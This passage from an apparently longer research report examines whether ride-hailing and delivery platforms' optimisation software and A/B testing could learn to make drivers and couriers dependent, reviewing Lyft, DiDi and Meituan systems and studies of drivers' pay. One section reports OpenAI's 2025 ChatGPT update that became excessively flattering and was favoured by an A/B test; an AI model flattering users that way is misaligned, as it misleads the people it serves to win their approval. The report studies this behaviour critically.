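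Krueger and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the outer loop may cover several rounds, so a learner that cooperated early on has already received the benefit when the loop compares scores. Their test of a different outer loop, which added up the rewards over the whole interval, supports this, because cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one round. The second is that a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards. This correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Q-learning with γ at 0 ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs from an unusual starting point that the researchers had chosen, but it always learned to defect from other starting points.

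Moving the learners to a different copy of the environment every round, so that each one's investment benefited another learner, reduced cooperation to near the ordinary level. The exception was a population of 10 with one-round intervals, where cooperation could still reach 20%.

Another experiment simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Recommending an article raised that type of reader's interest in the topic, and readers who liked what they saw used the site more. Each of the 20 trials trained 20 recommenders to predict clicks, with and without an outer loop of population-based training every ten steps. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps the audience had usually shrunk to a single type. When compared at equal accuracy, recommenders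 trained with the outer loop caused more change than those trained without it only above 60% accuracy, and less below that. Apparently only recommenders that were already fairly good could take advantage of the shift. Moving recommenders between environments did not help here.

A platform can have an equivalent of the shrinking audience. If an optimiser makes offers that only dependent drivers accept, the independent ones leave and the average dependence of the remaining drivers rises. This would look like capture in the averages, even though no individual driver had changed.

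### A/B testing as an outer optimiser

A company can itself act as an outer loop. In an A/B test, it gives two versions of its software to randomly chosen groups, compares a number such as retention, and then gives everyone the winner. Later it tests new versions against that one. Even if each version is myopic and none of the engineers has thought about rival apps, a version that happens to weaken drivers' ties to other platforms will keep more drivers, so it will tend to win.

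Drivers usually stay with the same version throughout a test, so each version's results include the later effects of its earlier offers. The length of the test works like a horizon, because only effects that appear before the test ends are counted. For example, a company might compare total profit per driver between version A, which always gives plain pay, and version B, which gives one streak bonus followed by low pay.

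| Length of test | Version A | Version B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $10 | $6 | A |
| 2 weeks | $20 | $20 | Tie |
| 3 weeks | $30 | $34 | B |
| 12 weeks | $120 | $160 | B |

If the company compared retention instead of profit, B would not have to recover the cost of the bonus at all.

Real tests fall on both sides of the dividing line. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting from three days to three months. Most of the paper's findings concern users, not suppliers. One platform disregards the first few days of data so that novelty does not distort the result. If a company dropped the first week of the driver test, it would exclude the entire cost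 of the streak bonus, and B would win a two-week test by $14 to $10.

The LessWrong post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that A/B testing would be a form of evolutionary optimisation if changes to a chatbot were random mutations and only those that improved retention survived. The post concedes that this optimisation is weak, because each test supplies only one bit of information, adopt or reject. Q-learning, by contrast, receives a number after every offer. Better short-term measures let companies run more tests, which would speed up selection. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) shows that as these measures improve, companies should run more and smaller experiments.

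OpenAI has documented a case in which an A/B test favoured a trait that the company did not want, though the people affected were chatbot users rather than workers or sellers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, which the company's guidelines discouraged. Some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off, but users in the A/B test seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing it three days later. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that users given this version in the test were more likely to come back daily. The test favoured flattery that already existed and had probably come from training, partly because training rewarded answers that users marked with a thumbs-up.

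### Slow feedback, noise and drivers who see it coming

The driver in the example becomes dependent in one week, which is much too fast. If she needs k weeks of bonuses before her other account lapses, the platform loses $4 a week for k weeks before it gains anything, and the scheme is profitable only if γ^k is more than 0.5. At γ = 0.9, it is profitable if dependence takes six weeks to form, but not if it takes seven. If dependence took eight weeks, an A/B test would need more than sixteen weeks to show any gain in profit, which is longer than most companies run one.

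In practice the company might not wait even that long. Sigerson and colleagues note that platforms tend to stop experiments early when the results look clearly bad, as the streak bonus would in its first weeks. Participants in their workshop thought that effects seldom switch between negative and positive over time, with exceptions including some pricing experiments and changes to content quality. But platforms that end bad-looking experiments early have fewer chances to see a loss turn into a gain. People joining and leaving cause a further delay. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) explains that a test soon after a change still measures the mix of users that the old algorithm left behind.

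A retention score avoids the delay, but it can be wrong. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds that people active on day seven are usually still active on day sixty, so it starts sending notifications every seven days. A streak bonus could distort a model's predictions in the same way. The model would rate drivers in the middle of a streak as certain to stay, even though they were keeping their Lyft accounts open. The optimiser would be rewarded for retention, but the platform would earn $6 instead of $10, and would earn nothing when it tried low pay.

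Noise makes the gain harder to detect. Suppose weekly profit per driver has a standard deviation of $40. To have an 80% chance of detecting a $4 difference in a single week's profit, at the usual 5% significance level, a company needs about 1,600 drivers in each group. If the bonus makes only one driver in four dependent, the average difference falls to $1 and the company needs about 25,000 drivers in each group, which may be more than a platform has outside the largest cities. The bonus would still be worth offering, even though the company would have trouble detecting the gain, because at γ = 0.9 a gain of $1 a week from next week on is worth $9 today and the bonus costs $4.

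*Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (Jeunen, 2024) confirms that this problem is common. Measures such as retention and long-term revenue are slow and insensitive, so companies often miss real effects. By combining short-term signals, Jeunen obtained the same statistical power with as little as 12% of the sample. With a saving like that, the test would need 3,000 drivers instead of 25,000. Companies have ordinary reasons to want better measurement, but it would also make the streak bonus easier to find.

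Drivers who foresee the pay cut could remove the gain. If a driver discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 a week, losing $4 every week from next week on is equivalent to losing $36 today, so she will not accept a smaller bonus. Paying her $36 turns the platform's $10 profit in the first week into a $26 loss. The later weeks are still worth $126, so the total is $100, the same as under plain pay. A driver with a factor of 0.5 values the same loss at only $4, so the original bonus is just enough for her. Allon and colleagues estimate that drivers discount heavily, which would favour the scheme if the estimate holds for decisions about months.

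Some economic models assume that suppliers plan ahead. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019), whose theory informed Uber's bonuses for busy periods, treats drivers as choosing trips with later earnings in mind. In *A Stochastic Growth Model for Online Platforms* (2026), contractors accept less at the start because seniority will give them priority for work later. In both models, though, suppliers can know the rules. If software gives a driver a bonus and only later learns that it can cut her pay, nobody at the company could have warned her, and the first drivers affected have no one to learn from.

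Later drivers can hear about it, and those already affected can react. At γ = 0.9, the streak bonus would be worth less than plain pay if low pay made more than about 4% of dependent drivers quit for good each week and the platform could not replace them. If they only reopened their Lyft accounts and went back to plain pay, the bonus would still be worth slightly more, even with half of them doing so every week.

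## What do deployed platform algorithms optimise, and can they detect dependence?

The streak bonus is an invented example, but ride-hailing and delivery companies have published descriptions of some of the software they run. These descriptions show what information about a driver each system uses, what it controls, what outcome it optimises and how far into the future it counts that outcome. The published systems may not be typical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* finds few well-documented uses of reinforcement learning outside games, robotics and language models, and a company has little reason to publish details of software designed to keep drivers from leaving.

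### Matching drivers with riders

Every few seconds, Lyft's software gathers the waiting requests and the free drivers and decides on all the matches together. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) shows why this can beat sending each rider the nearest car. For example, driver A is three minutes from a first rider and ten minutes from a second, who is about to request a ride. Driver B is two minutes from the first and five from the second. If Lyft sends B, the nearest car, to the first rider, A has to fetch the second, and the two pick-ups take twelve minutes in total. Sending A to the first rider and B to the second takes eight.

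The software gives each possible match a weight and picks the set of matches with the largest total, using each driver and rider at most once. In 2021 Lyft began calculating these weights from an estimate of what drivers will earn later, which it calls the driver value function. V(s) is the amount that a driver in state s can expect to earn over the following hours if she keeps driving for Lyft. In the paper's example, one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am earns $300 before logging off and another earns $150, so V for Oakland at 7 am is $225. Leaving out the chance of cancellation, the weight of a trip is

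fare + γ^d × V(destination) − V(start)

where γ is the discount factor and d is the length of the trip. Suppose a $45 trip from Oakland ends in San Francisco, where a driver can expect to earn another $200, and a $60 trip ends in a suburb where she can expect only $140. With no discounting, the first trip has a weight of $20 and the second has a weight of −$25, so the cheaper trip ranks higher. As trips come in, the software keeps adjusting V, much as Q-learning adjusts its estimates.

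All drivers share one model, in which the state consists of the driver's position, the time, the vehicle type, and nearby supply and demand. Two drivers waiting on the same corner in the same kind of car therefore have the same value, even if one has driven only for Lyft for years and the other has Uber open on a second phone. A driver who switches to Uber at noon might lower the average for everyone who starts in the same state, but that would not change what Lyft offers her in particular.

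Lyft's testing method also makes it unlikely that the company would select for dependence by accident. Lyft ran a switchback test, in which a whole region alternates between the old and new software. If only half the drivers had been given the new matcher, the better positioning of their cars would also have changed conditions for the other half. In a simplified version of the test, a random draw decides which matcher runs from midnight to 1 am on Monday, the other runs for the next hour, and the following week reverses the order. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, so Lyft needed periods of more than four hours. The new matcher cut the share of requests with no available driver by 13% and rider cancellations by 3%, and Lyft estimated the extra revenue at over $30 million a year.

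In a switchback test, every driver works under both the old matcher and the new one. If the new matcher gradually led a driver to give up Uber, she would still be without it during the hours when the old matcher was running, so the comparison would largely miss the effect. Even a month-long test may measure only what happens within a few hours.

The dispatcher mentioned earlier, which values the end point of each trip by the income a driver can expect for the rest of the day, belongs to DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company. DiDi fully deployed it in a major international market in late 2021. Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, explain that it keeps one value for each location and updates it every ten seconds, so the time of day matters only through the updates. The dispatcher scores each match by combining the fare, the change in location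 value and a penalty for things like a long pick-up, then multiplying the result by the predicted chance that the trip will be completed. In one city, tuning in a simulator divided the weight between fare and location value, giving the fare 43% at the start of the day and under 1% at the end, by which time the location values had become more reliable.

DiDi's engineers also average fares by location before the dispatch software learns from them, partly to keep marketing incentives for particular users from distorting the values. This makes it harder for the software to learn anything from bonuses.

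In a two-week test in five cities, DiDi alternated between the new dispatcher and a short-sighted one every three hours. Driver income rose by an average of 1.34%, weighted by the number of requests. It rose by 1.98% and 1.26% in the two cities with the most requests but fell by 0.74% in one of the smaller ones. After full deployment, one major measure improved by about 5.3% in a later comparison with other cities, although that comparison was not a randomised test.

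The system distinguishes between individual drivers in some ways. A separate model predicts cancellations from features of the driver and the order, and DiDi added special rules for cases such as new drivers. But the dispatcher's estimate of future income depends only on where the driver is.

### Offers that depend on a driver's record

DiDi's newer software in Brazil uses drivers' histories. *EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to offer a trip to a nearby driver at once or hold it briefly in case a better match appears. Its inputs include the driver's recent activity and statistics on her responses to earlier offers, along with the passenger's wait, the fare and local conditions. A driver with two apps open will presumably let more offers pass, so her response record could roughly indicate whether she has another platform to work on.

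The software puts each possible match into one of several tiers, each with its own delay. A completed trip earns one point and a cancellation loses points, with larger penalties when the passenger cancels than when the driver does. The reward also includes terms that discourage needless delays. The system is a contextual bandit, a bandit that takes the details of each case into account, and its reward does not increase if the driver is still working for DiDi the next month.

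In a 21-day test in five Brazilian cities, with the software alternating every half hour, completed trips rose by 0.49% and driver income by 0.50%. A cruder rule that held the least promising matches for 30 seconds lowered driver income by 3.3%.

DiDi has since replaced the hand-written points with a learned reward. In *ALIGN-HOLD*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) paired related decisions, one that ended in a completed trip and one that did not. A pair could concern the same passenger's request, the same driver within a limited period, or the same local market. They trained a model to score the completed one higher and used its scores as the reward. Over 28 days in five cities, completed trips rose by another 0.57% and driver income by 0.64%, and the system now runs throughout DiDi's Brazilian market. Managers no longer have to decide how many points to deduct for a cancellation, but the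 reward still depends on whether individual trips were completed.

The new version delayed almost the same share of offers as the old one but chose different ones. It delayed more offers in groups with long pick-ups or low historical acceptance, and fewer in groups with short pick-ups or high acceptance. If the acceptance record is the driver's own, a driver who ignores DiDi's offers while busy on another app would have her future offers delayed, and would probably get fewer of them because other drivers could accept first. Using two apps would pay less than it does now, which would give drivers a reason to settle on one.

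That would count as a side effect, not emergent capture. A driver who often ignores offers is less likely to complete this trip, so the software could learn to choose the same delay even if the delay had no effect on her use of other apps. The effect is also probably small, since the largest change in how often any group's offers were held was 0.28 percentage points. Both versions learned in a simulator built from past market data, which may not include gradual changes in drivers' habits.

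### Bonuses for moving and bonuses for working more

*A Two-armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* (2025) explains that matching produces more trips in the hours drivers already work, while subsidies to drivers raise sales by extending those hours. A bonus planner therefore influences how much of her time a driver gives to one platform more directly than a matching algorithm does.

Lyft's Personal Power Zones offer a driver a fixed bonus to go to a marked area where riders are likely to need cars, and pay it once she completes her next ride. *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ong, Freund and Crapis, 2021) reports that the system ran in all 320 of Lyft's cities and raised bookings by 0.5%. The system chooses which drivers to move, and where, to maximise short-run revenue from fares. A driver presumably loses the bonus if she switches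 to Uber before completing her next Lyft ride, but this switching cost lasts only until that ride ends.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, plans courier bonuses that cover several days. A typical bonus pays extra for 40 deliveries in a week and more for 55. *A General Framework for Budgeted Threshold Incentives on Request* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents software that produces a bonus plan within minutes after a manager chooses the couriers, days, type of bonus and budget. A manager might use it for a holiday or bad weather. The stated aim is to serve customers faster when couriers are scarce.

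The software works in four stages:

1. It uses past deliveries to predict how many each courier will complete on each coming day, as a range of possible numbers with probabilities.
2. It sorts couriers into a few groups by recent activity. Everyone in a group gets the same plan.
3. It estimates how each possible bonus would change the group's deliveries, and what it would cost.
4. It chooses one plan for each group so that the total gain is as large as possible within the budget.

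In the third stage, the software adjusts records of weeks without a bonus to match a short pilot, because Meituan has plenty of these records but few experiments with bonuses. Suppose that without a bonus, couriers in one group complete 30 deliveries in 60% of weeks and 50 in the other 40%, an average of 38. A pilot bonus raises the average to 42. The software then gives the 50-delivery weeks more weight, until they make up 60% of the total and the average is 42. If the bonus requires 50 deliveries, the software predicts that Meituan will pay it to 60% of the group. The real version includes many more patterns of work and also matches the number of days couriers were active.

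A courier won't do extra work for a target she would reach anyway, and she will ignore one that is far out of reach. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend setting targets just above a courier's usual volume. When they tested the system on courier records, they based the targets on each group's weekly totals over the previous 182 days. One option set the lowest target at the median, the next at a level that couriers beat in about 30% of weeks, and the highest at a level they beat in about 15%. Some plans also required up to six active days a week, which makes them similar to the invented streak bonus.

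The payments can make a single delivery very valuable. In the plans for this test, the bonus per delivery was 1.6 times as high at the second target as at the first, and the higher rate applied to all of a courier's deliveries. With a base rate of 0.5 yuan and targets of 40 and 55, a courier would get a bonus of 27 yuan for 54 deliveries and 44 yuan for 55, so the last delivery would add 17 yuan on top of its ordinary pay.

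If later targets are still based on recent delivery volumes, they will also rise when the bonus gets couriers to deliver more. A courier who gave up a second app to reach 40 deliveries might find that next season's target is 45, because others in her group did the same.

### What Meituan's software can detect

The software's inputs cover a courier's deliveries and active days for Meituan but not her work elsewhere. A courier who makes 24 deliveries for Meituan and 16 for a rival has the same record as one who makes 24 for Meituan and none elsewhere. A pilot could still partly distinguish them, because the first courier can reach a target of 40 by moving her other deliveries to Meituan, without working longer. If couriers like her are concentrated in one activity group, that group will respond strongly to the pilot and may get more of the budget. The software would then direct bonuses to people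 who work for several platforms, even though it has no data on other platforms.

The same objective would steer money away from couriers who have become dependent. Suppose a bonus raises one group's deliveries from 30 to 38 a week, while the same spending raises another group's from 60 to 61 because its members already work all the hours they can. A planner that maximises extra deliveries will spend on the first group. If couriers in that group later drop their other apps and make 38 deliveries without a bonus, paying them one would add less, so bonuses would go mainly to people who can still work elsewhere. Like the myopic optimiser that cuts pay for any driver who is already dependent, this planner could exploit dependence without being rewarded for creating it.

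This follows from the stated objective, but nobody has observed it at Meituan. Wu and colleagues tested the software in two ways, neither of which was a live trial of the bonuses.

The first test used records from 3,000 couriers over 595 days in 2025 and 2026. For each of 45 weeks, the software made plans from earlier data, and the researchers compared its predictions with the deliveries couriers later made. Its typical error in predicting a plan's cost was about 22%, compared with 66% when it used a single-number forecast instead of a range of possible outcomes. But the couriers never received these plans, so the plans could not have affected their deliveries. The test therefore shows that the software is fairly good at predicting who would reach a target, but does not show whether the target would make anyone work more.

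To answer that question, the researchers invented rules for how couriers respond. With a one-week pilot, the software's plans fell about 21% short of the largest possible gain in deliveries, while a conventional trial with the same amount of experimental data fell 42% short. A four-week pilot did almost as well as an 18-week trial. Even the 18-week trial would be poorly suited to finding dependence, because it lasts that long only to collect enough one-week observations, and it compares what couriers do during the bonus period, not months later.

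Wu and colleagues write that the framework refits its models every week "in operation", which suggests that Meituan uses at least part of it. The framework is probably not unusual, since they cite several other systems that allocate courier bonuses and driver subsidies in a similar way.

### Predicting who will log off and who will accept

A platform that wanted to reward its software for keeping drivers would need to predict who will leave. *Frailty-Aware Transformer for Recurrent Survival Modeling of Driver Retention in Ride-Hailing Platforms* is weaker evidence that platforms can do this than its title suggests, because it uses "retention" to mean staying logged in. Its Toronto model estimates the risk, at each moment of an idle period, that a driver will log off before her next trip. The model does not distinguish a driver who goes home for the night from one who opens another app, or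 predict whether either will still be driving next month.

The model of when drivers log off uses more individual information than any of the deployed systems described here. It takes in a driver's sequence of idle periods and how each ended, along with her earnings and trips so far. It also learns a set of numbers for each driver to represent habits that the other data leave out. It combines all of this into a score r, and the risk of logging off is a shared baseline multiplied by e^r, so adding 0.7 to a driver's score roughly doubles her risk. Researchers at the University of Toronto tested the model on data from January to March 2020 and proposed it as a tool for platforms. It only makes predictions, so a company would still have to connect it to a bonus or other offer.

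*Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* (Nouli, Parmentier and Schiffer, 2025) proposes an algorithm that sets the pay for each job to maximise the platform's profit. It uses the pay and the job's features to estimate the chance that a worker will accept, and weighs the saving from a low offer against the risk that nobody takes the job before it expires.

An invented example shows how such a system could respond to dependence without any information about rival apps. A job brings the platform $20. Half of workers accept it at $8 and 80% at $12, so the expected profit is $6.00 at the lower rate and $6.40 at the higher one, and the platform offers $12. Then a rival leaves the city. Now 75% accept at $8 and 90% at $12, so the expected profits become $9.00 and $7.20. Once the software has learned the new acceptance rates, it cuts the offer to $8.

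Nouli and colleagues' algorithm could not itself learn to bring about that change. In their model, a worker appears for one step, takes a job or turns everything down, and leaves, so today's offer cannot affect how the same person responds tomorrow. In simulations based on real ride-hailing data, the algorithm did 8% to 20% better than simpler pay rules, largely because it avoided paying more than necessary. It also did better when it modelled different groups of workers separately, so a company using it would have a reason to sort workers by what they will accept. The paper presents the algorithm as a proposal, not a system in use.

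### Which systems could learn to create dependence?

As described, none of these systems has everything it would need to learn to make workers or sellers dependent. It would need a signal that correlates with dependence, a way to increase dependence, an objective that rewards the increase, and enough variation in its actions to learn from. The Lyft and DiDi matchers account for the value of future work but don't use a driver's individual history. DiDi's hold control has a usable signal, but it can only delay offers, and its reward doesn't include anything that happens after the trip.

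Meituan's planner comes closest to a system that could learn to make workers dependent. It has couriers' individual work histories, bonuses that can draw them away from other platforms, and pilots that vary those bonuses. Its score rises as soon as deliveries move from a rival to Meituan, so it could learn to encourage couriers to work only for Meituan during a bonus period. But its score does not rise if their accounts on other platforms then lapse and they accept worse pay in the spring.

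A company could add that missing incentive fairly easily. The framework allows outcomes other than deliveries, so an operator could use a prediction of how much each courier will work over the next three months. The prediction would need data on what couriers did after earlier bonuses, which a platform can collect by continuing to record their deliveries.

| System | Status | Inputs | What it controls | Reward | Horizon | Main gap |
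|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft matcher | In use from 2021 | Place, time, vehicle type, local supply and demand | Who gets which trip | Driver earnings | The following hours | No individual history; short horizon |
| DiDi dispatcher | In use from 2021 | Location, plus a predicted chance of completion | Who gets which trip | Fares, with penalties such as long pick-ups | The driver's working day | Future value ignores individual history; short horizon |
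| DiDi hold control | In use in Brazil | Driver's activity and past responses, trip details, local conditions | Delay before an offer | Completed trips | One offer | Weak lever; short horizon |
| Lyft location bonuses | In use by 2021 | Supply and demand by location | Bonus for moving to an area | Fare revenue | Short run | Aimed at position; short horizon |
| Meituan threshold bonuses | Apparently in use; published tests are replays and simulations | Past deliveries and active days | Targets, required days and payments | Extra deliveries within a budget | The bonus period, often a week | No credit for later work |
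| Toronto log-off model | Proposed | Driver's idle periods, earnings and learned habits | Nothing | Accurate prediction | The current idle period | No lever |
| Acceptance-based pay | Proposed | Job features and estimated preferences | Pay for each job | Platform profit | Many jobs, but one decision per worker | Each worker appears only once |

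## What has been measured about drivers' dependence and pay?

Uber does not disclose everything that goes into its pay offers, so outside researchers have mostly studied how drivers respond to pay changes and what they earn. Nobody has yet measured a driver's whole loss from leaving the platform. Economists have measured one part of it, the driver's outside option, better than the others.

### What access to Lyft changes

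*Outside Options and Labor Supply* (Caldwell and Oehlsen, 2026) compared Uber drivers who could also work for a rival with drivers who could not. Access to a single rival nearly doubled the firm-specific elasticity of drivers' hours, which measures how strongly their hours at Uber respond to Uber's pay.

*Monopsony and the Gender Wage Gap* (Caldwell and Oehlsen, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, describes the set-up. Lyft did not operate in Houston between November 2016 and May 2017. In Boston, Lyft accepted only cars from 2004 or later while Uber accepted cars from 2001, so the owner of a 2003 car could drive only for Uber. The researchers offered random samples of drivers in both cities a week without Uber's commission. A driver who normally gave up 20% of her fares earned 25% more that week, and one who gave up 28% earned 39% more. Half of the drivers got the offer a week later than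 the rest, which provided a comparison group.

A driver can work more hours for Uber by giving up time at home or by driving less for another platform. If she spends 20 hours a week on Uber, gets a 10% raise and gives up an hour at home to drive, her Uber hours rise by 5%, an elasticity of 0.5. If she also drives for Lyft, she may move an hour from there as well, which would bring the increase to 10% and the elasticity to 1.

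These invented figures are close to the real ones. Caldwell and Oehlsen's elasticities imply a markdown of 68% for drivers without a rival to turn to and about 50% for drivers with one. A 68% markdown corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.47, and a 50% markdown to an elasticity of 1, under the standard formula 1/(1 + e), which an earlier version of their paper also uses.

The 68% is the markdown that would maximise profit for a company that considered only how drivers' hours respond to pay within a week. Nobody observed a markdown that large in drivers' pay. Uber's commission in these cities was between 20% and 28%, and Fisher calculates that, including the booking fee, about 34% of what passengers paid around 2017 did not reach drivers. Uber therefore cannot have kept half the value of an extra hour of driving, let alone two-thirds, unless that hour was worth far more to Uber than the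 fares it brought in.

The gap between the two groups is better evidence than either markdown. It supports the earlier suggestion that a driver who stops considering Lyft gives Uber more room to lower her pay. But these drivers could not drive for Lyft because of their city or their car, whereas a driver who has let her Lyft account lapse can usually reopen it. People with thirteen-year-old cars may differ from other drivers in ways that affect how they respond to a raise, and comparing Houston with Boston mixes the effect of Lyft with other differences between the cities.

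The 2018 version also has evidence on threshold bonuses like the forty-trip Quest. In the second half of 2017, Uber offered drivers in one large American city a lump sum for reaching a trip target, and the sum varied more or less at random among drivers with the same target and similar histories. Many drivers with a target of forty trips finished on exactly forty, and more did so when the bonus was larger. This cluster at forty was bigger among men whose cars qualified for Lyft than among men whose cars did not, so drivers would probably have made some of the extra trips for Lyft otherwise. The bonus periods lasted three or four days, and the analysis does not cover whether drivers went back to Lyft afterwards.

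The pay experiments leave out many of the people most likely to be dependent. They covered only drivers who averaged at most 25 hours a week in Boston and 40 in Houston. Most of the ride-hailing drivers Schor and colleagues interviewed in Boston relied on platform income for basic expenses. A driver who pays her rent from Uber may already be working every hour she can, and in an earlier version of Caldwell and Oehlsen's paper, the drivers with the longest hours responded least to a raise. But all the offers were raises, so the experiments could not show who would leave if pay fell.

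Uber supplied the data under an agreement with MIT, and Oehlsen once worked for the company. Caldwell and Oehlsen say that nobody reviewed the 2026 paper before circulation except to check it for confidential information.

### Why one estimate is 15% and another 68%

Fisher's estimate of Uber's power is much lower. He concludes that it depressed drivers' earnings by about 15% around 2017.

Fisher inferred how sensitive drivers and passengers were by assuming that Uber chose the fare and commission that earned it the most. He did not observe how drivers respond to pay. Uber charged about $44 for an hour of travel and kept 34% of it, out of which it spent about 18% of the fare on insurance, payment fees and taxes. Earlier experiments with fares had shown that passengers have plenty of alternatives in the long run, so competition for passengers would have pushed the commission down to roughly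 the level of those costs. Fisher attributes the remaining 15 percentage points to power over drivers, which implies that drivers' response to pay has an elasticity of 4.27.

| Estimate | Elasticity | How far pay falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Caldwell and Oehlsen, no access to a rival | About 0.5 | 68% |
| Caldwell and Oehlsen, access to one rival | About 1 | About 50% |
| Fisher's elasticity in the standard formula | 4.27 | 19% |
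| Fisher, after fares and waiting times adjust | 4.27 | 15% |

The first three rows compare pay with what the work is worth to Uber. The last row compares pay with what drivers would earn if Uber had no power over them, once everything else had adjusted. Fisher says his figure is smaller than those based on short-term changes in pay because it allows for this adjustment, but the table shows that the adjustment accounts for only four points of the gap, while the elasticity accounts for most of it.

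Time probably explains much of the difference in elasticity. Caldwell and Oehlsen measured what drivers did in one week, whereas Fisher used the effects of fare changes six months later. In a review of the evidence, Caldwell and colleagues cite work by Bassier and Manning that found an elasticity of 1 to 2 in the short run and 4 to 6 in the long run. The review also describes an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, which offered workers randomly chosen rates of 5 to 15 cents per image tagged. The elasticity was about 0.1, which would imply a markdown of 91% under the standard formula. Workers who have already opened a task will often finish it whatever the rate, but they can choose not to come back.

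If an hour's work is worth $20 to the platform, the most profitable hourly pay is $10 at an elasticity of 1 and $16.20 at an elasticity of 4.27. Software that learns only from each week's response could therefore cut pay much too far and lose drivers over the following months, which would hurt drivers without making the platform any richer.

Fisher's method would understate Uber's power if the company was keeping its commission low in 2017 to recruit drivers and outgrow Lyft. Fisher replies that Uber's losses in those years came from other ventures, such as self-driving cars, and that the model passed a test on later data. From 2021, Seattle required Uber to pay drivers at least $1.33 a mile and 57 cents a minute for each trip, and Uber raised fares by 40%. The model predicts that drivers would then wait longer because there would be fewer passengers, and that their hourly earnings would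 fall by 11% overall. Uber reported a fall of 10%, which is close to the prediction, but both that figure and the fare increase are Uber's own.

The same mechanism explains the last four points in the table. If a rule lowered the commission by 15 percentage points, drivers would keep about 23% more of each fare. In the model, Uber would respond by raising fares, passengers would take fewer trips, and drivers would spend more time waiting, so their hourly earnings would rise by only 14%. With other plausible figures for Uber's costs and commission, the gain ranges from 2% to 34%. Fisher thinks costs and commission were most likely either unrelated or positively correlated. When they rise and fall together, the estimate stays between 14% and 16%.

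### What flexible hours are worth

Another reason a driver can lose a lot by leaving is that the job suits her. In *The Value of Flexible Work*, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues used records of when Uber drivers chose to work to estimate the lowest pay each driver would accept in each hour.

A driver might work an evening hour for $10 but want $30 to give up an afternoon hour with her children. If Uber pays $20 an hour, she drives only in the evening and earns $10 more than the least she would have accepted. A shift that required both hours would pay $40, the least she would accept for the two, so she would gain nothing. Chen and colleagues estimate that drivers gain more than twice as much from Uber's arrangement as they would from less flexible ones, and that drivers would cut their hours by more than two-thirds if they had to work inflexible hours at the same pay.

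Angrist, Caldwell and Hall (2017), in *Uber vs. Taxi*, tested a different kind of commitment. Taxi drivers in many cities pay a fixed sum to lease a cab's licence and then keep all the fares. The researchers offered Uber drivers in Boston the same deal, letting them pay upfront and then drive without commission. A driver who normally pays 25% commission would earn more with a $100 lease once her fares passed $400. Many drivers who would have come out ahead turned the lease down. The researchers concluded that drivers gain considerably from being able to work without one.

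In *Worker Welfare in the Gig Economy*, Fisher (2024) estimates that British food couriers also gain from their work, by an average of £1,000 a month, but miss out on a fifth of what they could gain because they misjudge the benefits. Over twelve weeks, the average gain comes to about £2,800, which is roughly what a courier would lose if she had to give up food delivery altogether.

These findings are the best evidence against treating every dependent driver as a victim, but they don't show how much of the benefit of flexibility depends on staying with one company. A driver who leaves Uber loses little of that benefit if she can choose her hours at Lyft, but most of it if Lyft isn't available. This may be one reason access to a single rival makes such a difference in Caldwell and Oehlsen's results.

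Flexibility is also worth different amounts to different drivers. Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2022), one of whom was an Uber employee, found that drivers who adjust their hours to demand earn more than average. Drivers who need particular hours may not, although they may still benefit from having the work at all. The mother who can drive only during school hours is in this second group, so she may earn less than average and still have a lot to lose by leaving.

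At the time of the 2017 Uber studies, the company paid American drivers by the mile and the minute, with surcharges at busy times. Being able to choose their hours is worth less to drivers if their pay falls or becomes hard to predict. British drivers complained of both after Uber changed its pay system in 2023.

### British drivers' pay before and after dynamic pricing

Uber used to take a fixed share of each British fare, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had extended it to the rest of the country. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, depending on the route, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

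*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) audits 1.5 million trips made by 258 Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024, using data the drivers had obtained from Uber under data protection law. The University of Oxford team worked with Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps gig workers obtain their records and campaigns on their behalf.

Drivers' average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation but before fuel, insurance and other costs. These figures count all the time a driver is logged in and available, as an employment tribunal had ruled they should. Uber counts only time spent driving to or carrying a passenger, and by that measure average pay fell from £37.01 an hour to £35.91.

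Pay per logged-in hour fell by 14%, but pay per busy hour fell by only 3%. Dividing one by the other suggests that drivers were busy for about 60% of their logged-in time before the change and 53% after it. If they had stayed as busy as before, pay per logged-in hour would have fallen by about 66p instead of £3.14, so most of the loss came from longer waits between jobs. Even the 66p may be too high, because Binns and colleagues adjusted for inflation with the Retail Prices Index, which usually rises faster than Britain's main consumer price index.

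Drivers who met the researchers blamed their waits for work on recruitment, and one mentioned 10,000 new drivers on the road. Uber does not pay for waiting time, so extra drivers cost it little and shorten passengers' waits. A company can lower hourly earnings by recruiting, without making anyone more dependent or using software that treats drivers differently. If large numbers did keep joining while earnings fell, they probably had poor alternatives.

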